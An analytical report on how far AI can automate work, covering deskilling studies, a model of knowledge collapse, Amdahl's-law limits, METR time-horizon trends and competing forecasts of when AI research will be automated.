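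*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. It compared only examinations done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the study was not randomised, and the doctors may have had healthier patients or a heavier workload in the second period. Three months is also a surprisingly short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when working without AI,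 which would be easier to reverse.

For programmers, the better evidence is about skills they never acquire. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for the others. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Within the AI group, those who handed over the coding mostly scored below 40 percent, while those who asked for explanations scored 65 percent or more.

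This is close to Bainbridge's worry about successors, although a quiz taken right after a short task is weak evidence of what a programmer knows after a year. The support staff who kept some of their gains when their assistant was down had read each suggestion and decided whether to send it, which is more like asking for an explanation than handing over the work.

### A model of knowledge collapse

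If many people stop learning, a profession or a society may lose knowledge too. Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar modelled this in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), summarised in the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026). In their model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how shares differ from bonds, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as when one plans to retire. People study their own problems mainly for their own benefit, but they also add a little to general knowledge, for instance when a programmer fixes a rare bug and posts the solution online. If an AI agent can give them advice fitted to their situation, they have less reason to study and so add less to general knowledge.

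A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this could lead to collapse. Let the stock of general knowledge be 100, and let a tenth of it go out of date each year. If learning adds an amount $e$ each year, then

$$K_{t+1} = 0.9K_t + e.$$

With $e = 10$, the stock stays at 100. If people start to rely on AI and $e$ falls to 7, the stock declines and settles at 70. If AI is more accurate and $e$ falls to 5, the stock declines towards 50. But general knowledge also makes it worthwhile to learn about one's own situation. If people with access to AI stop learning altogether once the stock is below 60, then with $e = 5$ the stock falls below that level in the sixteenth year and goes on shrinking towards zero. By then the AI's personal advice is also of little use, because nobody knows enough to apply it.

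In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, while very accurate AI leaves them worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues propose suspending agentic AI until the stock of knowledge has recovered, then permanently capping its accuracy. That would be a drastic policy to base on a theoretical model. Compulsory training and better ways of sharing knowledge also reduce the risk, without limiting AI's accuracy.

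The conclusion depends heavily on how much general knowledge AI contributes. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative notes that a collapse of general knowledge becomes less likely if AI produces new insights, but that the stock of knowledge still erodes unless this effect is very strong. The effect now looks strong in mathematics, but it is probably weaker in trades where people learn from unpublished cases. The initiative also cites falling activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, as suggestive evidence of erosion. But programmers who get a correct answer from AI don't need to post the question, so less activity doesn't necessarily mean that programmers know less.

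### Skills that people can afford to lose

Losing a skill does not always do harm. Hardly anyone can calculate a square root by hand, and engineers manage well without the skill. The rescue procedure that Limoncelli's team abandoned took a great deal of skill, and customers were better off without it. The Polish doctors' lower detection rate would matter much less if the AI were always available and found more adenomas than the doctors had ever found alone.

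Friedrichsen doubts that AI will become good enough to work unsupervised, because he expects language models will always make some errors. That standard is too high, since companies already rely on people, who also make errors. A firm can let its staff lose a skill if the AI makes fewer serious mistakes than the people it replaced and the firm has some other way to detect and repair those mistakes. It may still need people with the old skill for rare failures. Friedrichsen mentions that a few specialists could keep doing the work themselves so that others can call them in.

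Deciding which skills are obsolete takes knowledge as well. Limoncelli's team could drop the rescue because its members knew what the procedure was for and what customers wanted. Suppose the manufacturer's system learns to pay the foundry early, and the clerk and the purchasing manager both retire. Five years later, a new finance director notices the early payments and considers stopping them. Nobody at the company can tell her whether the foundry still needs the money, and the system's records show only that the company has always paid this way. She could ask the foundry, but it has an interest in keeping the early payments. It would have been easier for the clerk to add a sentence to the system's instructions giving the reason for the payments and the name of the person who agreed to them.

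## Forecasts of how the limit may change

Some part of a job may stay with people however good AI becomes. If AI does a share $p$ of the work $s$ times as fast and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and the same calculation limited the gain for a researcher who spends half her time coding. With $p = 0.9$, setting $s = 10$ gives $1/0.19$, or about 5.3, and no value of $s$ gives more than ten.

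The formula uses working time, and a system can take over a larger share of the cases than of the time. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 invoices take the clerk four minutes each, and the other 50 take her 24 minutes each because something is odd about them. A system that handles the 950 has taken over 95 percent of the invoices but only 76 percent of her 5,000 minutes. The office can then process invoices at most 4.2 times as fast.

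The formula misleads when a company can reorganise the work. Suppose the clerk's remaining job is to approve every payment, which takes a tenth of the original time. If she checks one payment in twenty instead, her part takes 0.005 of the original time, and with $s = 10$ the office works $1/(0.005 + 0.09) \approx 10.5$ times as fast. This exceeds the limit of ten, even though no machine has learned to do her job. However, she no longer sees most of the forged invoices.

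More attempts can also make up for worse judgement. A researcher whose ideas work one time in four has a 90 percent chance of at least one success in eight tries. An agent whose ideas work one time in 40 needs about 100 tries to do as well, since $1 - 0.975^{100} \approx 0.92$. It may run them in a day or two, much as the agents that tried around 150 training methods did. But this works only if a program can identify the successful tries. Otherwise a person has to read all 100 results, which increases the amount of human work.

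The share $p$ also changes as models improve. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on delegated tasks of two to four hours, so a ceiling calculated in March was probably out of date by autumn. Most forecasts of when AI will be able to work without people are in effect forecasts of how $p$ will change.

### Extending the trends

The best-known trend is in METR's time horizons. METR gives an agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt most of them too. It then fits a curve to the agent's results, which one can write as

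$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}.$$

Here $P$ is the agent's chance of success, $t$ is the time a human expert needs for the task, and $b$ controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the agent's 50-percent time horizon. It measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long the agent can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

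Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 through 2025, and forecasts that assumed this pace would continue were too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, when the best model had reached about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) acknowledges that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours by early March.

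A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings from the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, at which agents would reach month-long tasks in about May 2027. At seven months per doubling, they would reach them in the spring of 2028. But the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from the low end moves the May 2027 date to October 2027, and starting from the high end moves it to July 2026, which has already passed. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* makes a vaguer but probably sounder forecast that, if recent trends hold, agents may in under a decade match human researchers on difficult projects lasting months.

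The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon estimates. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, including tasks that no human tester finished. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

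Increasing the length of tasks AI can complete by the same multiple may not always be equally hard, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people half an hour are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows yet how hard it is to go from a day to a month, because METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

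The kind of task matters more than its length in judging whether automation depends on human understanding. METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear instructions and a result that a program can check, so people have already chosen the goal, framed the problem and built the verifier. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, and warns that somebody who knows the project would often be faster. An agent with a one-month horizon could do a month of a newcomer's work from a good brief, but the horizon wouldn't show whether the agent could write the brief.

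In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR added longer and more open-ended tasks and asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Performance on tasks that a program can check continued to rise exponentially.

Other forecasters extrapolate from Anthropic's figures, in which the share of research and development work that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, concludes that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August reaches 90 percent around November 2027. An S-shaped curve through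 the same two points reaches 90 percent around January 2027, assuming the odds of Claude leading a task grow by a constant factor each month.

Neither curve accounts for which tasks remain. If staff handed over the easiest work first, the last tenth could take longer to hand over than all the rest. People still supervise, correct and approve work rated "leads", so Claude could lead all of Anthropic's research while every project still depended on someone who understood it.

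### Models of AI research that speeds itself up

A trend line treats AI's progress as something that happens at its own pace. Several forecasters instead model a loop, in which better AI does more research and the research produces better AI. Kwa built a deliberately simple one in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It uses Amdahl's law with the automated work taking no time, so if AI does a fraction $f$ of the tasks, each person's labour counts $1/(1-f)$ times. The fraction depends on effective compute $E$, which is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

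$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \left(\frac{E}{E_{50}}\right)^{v},$$

where $E_{50}$ is the level at which AI can do half the tasks.

The forecast depends almost entirely on $v$, which describes how readily better AI turns into more automation. Going from half the tasks to 99 percent means raising the left side from 1 to 99. This takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute at the optimistic end of Kwa's range ($v = 1/1.5$) and about 240 million times as much at the pessimistic end ($v = 1/4.2$). Kwa assumes that effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year in early 2026. At that constant rate, the increase would take under three years in the optimistic case and seven and a half in the pessimistic case, not counting any acceleration from the loop.

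Kwa's median date for 99 percent automation is 2032, though he calls his parameters educated guesses and doesn't put much weight on the exact year. In his model, people never leave the process entirely. He doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, and he regards early taste as much the same thing as the planning that goes into coding. If the shadow evaluations are a better guide, and agents can be very good at engineering but still poor at deciding what a result means, a single $f$ for both skills is too simple.

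The AI Futures Project gives research taste a larger role in its forecast. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027, and it has since built a model with 33 parameters. In the model's early phase, AI automates coding. Later, AI systems with better research taste than any human get more out of each experiment, which speeds up progress again even if coding can't go any faster. Kwa finds the model extremely sensitive to some of its inputs. Changing only the one that describes whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

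The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved much earlier. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. As late as August, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, gave a 50 percent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. In November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

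The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast had given that less than a 4 percent chance. They reran the model and kept only the simulated futures that matched this figure. In those futures, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher is February 2027, though it moves later when they also require a small acceleration in May.

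Filtering in this way is reasonable if the model is sound and the world has turned out to be one of its faster versions. But a model that gave the observed result less than a 4 percent chance may be wrong in ways that filtering won't fix, and Lifland and colleagues could not settle on what had gone wrong. METR also would not be surprised if the true overall acceleration were only 1.3, in which case AI's contribution would be about 1.2 and most of the reason for the new dates would disappear. Lifland and colleagues' simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, but several of these also start from Anthropic's figures or METR's analysis of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

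A company is defined as having superhuman AI researchers when it would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. This definition still leaves room for people, because the company might do better with both. For a time, chess programs could beat the best human players but still played better with a human partner. A laboratory could be in a similar position for a while, with people contributing only an occasional decision about which question to pursue.

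In Lifland and colleagues' median simulation, AI's research taste already matches that of a median human researcher in September 2026. Results from tests in which a reliable score guides the agent roughly support this, but those from *TASTE* and the shadow evaluations, in which the agent had no such score, do not.

### How much computing power holds research back

METR's finding also allows a rough check on the models, because research needs experiments as well as labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would require. Part of the progress in AI comes from larger training runs, which better ideas do not speed up, so the ideas would have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power matter equally to finding them, research output is proportional to

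$$\sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{compute}}.$$

If output grows with the square root of labour when computing power is fixed, doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that Anthropic's researchers are now effectively working about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

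Kwa had assumed that labour counts for much less, between 12 and 35 percent of the combined effect of labour and computing power. At those shares, even if doubling both would double output, doubling output with labour alone would take between $2^{1/0.35} \approx 7$ and $2^{1/0.12} \approx 320$ times as much labour. AI has surely not multiplied Anthropic's labour by 320. So if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, a shortage of computing power holds research back less than Kwa's 12 percent figure implied.

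Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He thinks the acceleration rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, which he has seen economists endorse, but that computing power could still become the limit somewhat later. The benefits of some algorithms also appear only in very large training runs, which extra researchers can't replace. He therefore expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before, but is only moderately more confident that runaway progress would follow.

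A tenfold speed-up would imply, by Amdahl's law, that the work Anthropic's researchers still do at human speed took up no more than a tenth of their old working time. Human judgement might fit into that tenth, because telling an agent to start again takes a few minutes. Judgement would then be scarce but take little time, so the formula could make it look unimportant. Alternatively, the tenfold estimate may be too high. Cotra is very uncertain about it, and presents her extrapolation to superintelligence within a year as naive.

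### Company goals and expert opinion

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, it announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern". The forecasting site FutureSearch put the chance that this announcement meets the milestone's strict terms at only 43 percent, largely because they require the system to be "autonomous". Company goals are useful evidence of what the best-informed people think is achievable, but the company also decides what counts as success.

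Google DeepMind has published thresholds for the automation and acceleration of machine-learning research, and reports that its Gemini 4 Argon model has reached neither. In October, FutureSearch gave a 31 percent chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one before the end of 2027. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Lifland and colleagues' forecast unless Google is well behind Anthropic or slow to report.

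Expert forecasts have a mixed record. In interviews with Epoch AI in 2024, AI researchers mostly expected AI to take over engineering work such as coding and debugging first, and it did. But they were discussing systems far weaker than today's, so the interviews are of little use for predicting dates. Some of the people who follow the subject most closely have been too cautious. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

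Greenblatt also co-wrote the January report from CSET, which was based on a July 2025 workshop. The experts there disagreed about whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off, and the report warned that new data might not settle the question, because people with different views also make different assumptions about how AI research works. Events in November partly supported this warning. METR's findings persuaded several forecasters that full automation was near, and within three weeks a sceptic had used other companies' data to argue the opposite.

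The forecasts also differ in what they leave for people to do.

| Forecast | Date or probability | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|
| METR, from time horizons | Months-long research projects in under a decade | Choose and specify the task, build the check |
| Todd, from Anthropic's ratings | Claude leads research by mid-2027 | Supervise, correct and approve |
| Kwa | 99% of AI research and development in 2032 | A share of the tasks that shrinks but never vanishes |
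| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 | Perhaps add something, though AI alone would beat people alone |
| Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% for AI able to do all white-collar work before 2028 | Nothing that AI could not do |
| OpenAI's goal | Automated researcher by March 2028 | Depends on OpenAI's definition |

### Why the change may be slower

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) is sceptical of benchmark trends and compares them with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their companies. Extending METR's trend gives an 80-percent time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. The central estimates for internal work are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the benchmark figure is 133 and 177 times as long. When Naam compares benchmark and internal results for the same models, the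 ratios are still 33 and 41.

The gap depends partly on the 80 percent standard. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46 percent of two- to four-hour tasks, so their 50-percent horizon is probably a couple of hours. If agents manage 80 percent of 12-minute tasks and 46 percent of tasks fifteen times as long, they must often fail on short tasks for reasons other than length, such as a vague request or a fact nobody told them. Some tasks may also be impossible for anyone. If 15 percent of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall.

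Naam is right that a benchmark horizon is a bad estimate of what an agent will do unaided in an office. His data are less informative about Anthropic, which he criticises for publishing less of this kind of information. A low horizon doesn't contradict METR's estimate of the acceleration, because agents that fail often can still speed up research if their failures do little damage and somebody or something catches them.

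Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between what AI can do in principle, the products people build with it, and its adoption, which depends on how fast organisations, laws and habits change. Factory owners, for example, needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and the work inside them. The surveys of firms fit this argument well, since most companies that use AI still use it lightly. The argument fits AI companies such as Anthropic much less well, because they start using a new model internally before they release it and their staff can rebuild their own tools around it.

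Other sceptics expect judgement to stay scarce, because AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that they mistake AI being bad at hard-to-check tasks for AI not improving at them. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on these tasks. Developers can train AI on them with the usual methods, though it takes longer, and skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to some extent. He expects four more years of existing trends to bring superhuman performance on many hard-to-check tasks. It could happen in as little as a year if AI discovers more efficient ways to learn, and a computer can measure whether a learning method is more efficient.

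That last step is the strongest part of Todd's argument, because it would let AI use its existing strength to fix its weakness. It is also the least certain, since the one published attempt to have agents invent such a method went badly. The evidence on existing trends is mixed. Models have become much better at designing studies in political science, but *TASTE* found little sign of progress in judging proposals. Todd acknowledges that research taste may be improving more slowly than average. Kapoor, who helped run the shadow evaluations, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

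Reed's view that skill needs practice leads to a slower forecast for a different reason. Even a very fast AI system may have to wait a year to learn whether a new supplier is reliable. In the formula, this waiting belongs to the part that nobody can speed up, even if no person is working during that time.

### Whether the forecasts apply to business processes

AI research is unusually well suited to automation because a few companies employ the people who build the systems, nearly all their work leaves code and logs, and many of their goals can be scored. An improvement that Anthropic makes to Claude's research ability helps every project in the company. The manufacturer gets the same improvement, but the new model will have no more information about the foundry than the old one had.

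A future AI system may be much better at learning local facts by reading old emails or asking a clerk, but it can't deduce an agreement that two people made over the phone. So the general part of $p$ could rise quickly at every company at once, while the local part rises at each company only as fast as its records, staff and customers allow.

Lifland and colleagues' forecast for all white-collar work is the only one here that covers the purchasing office directly, but it is about what AI will be able to do. Even the best purchasing expert would not know about the foundry on her first morning. She would need access to the files and somebody willing to talk to her. If AI reaches that level, the manufacturer will no longer need to write down its process before automating it, but it will still have to let the system read its files and ask its staff questions.

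METR makes the same distinction when it warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do all jobs, since most jobs depend on earlier conversations, on other people and on standards that no program can score. New employees learn these things over several months by making small mistakes that colleagues correct. An AI system could learn them faster if it remembers the corrections and sees thousands of cases, but a single late payment might lose the foundry.
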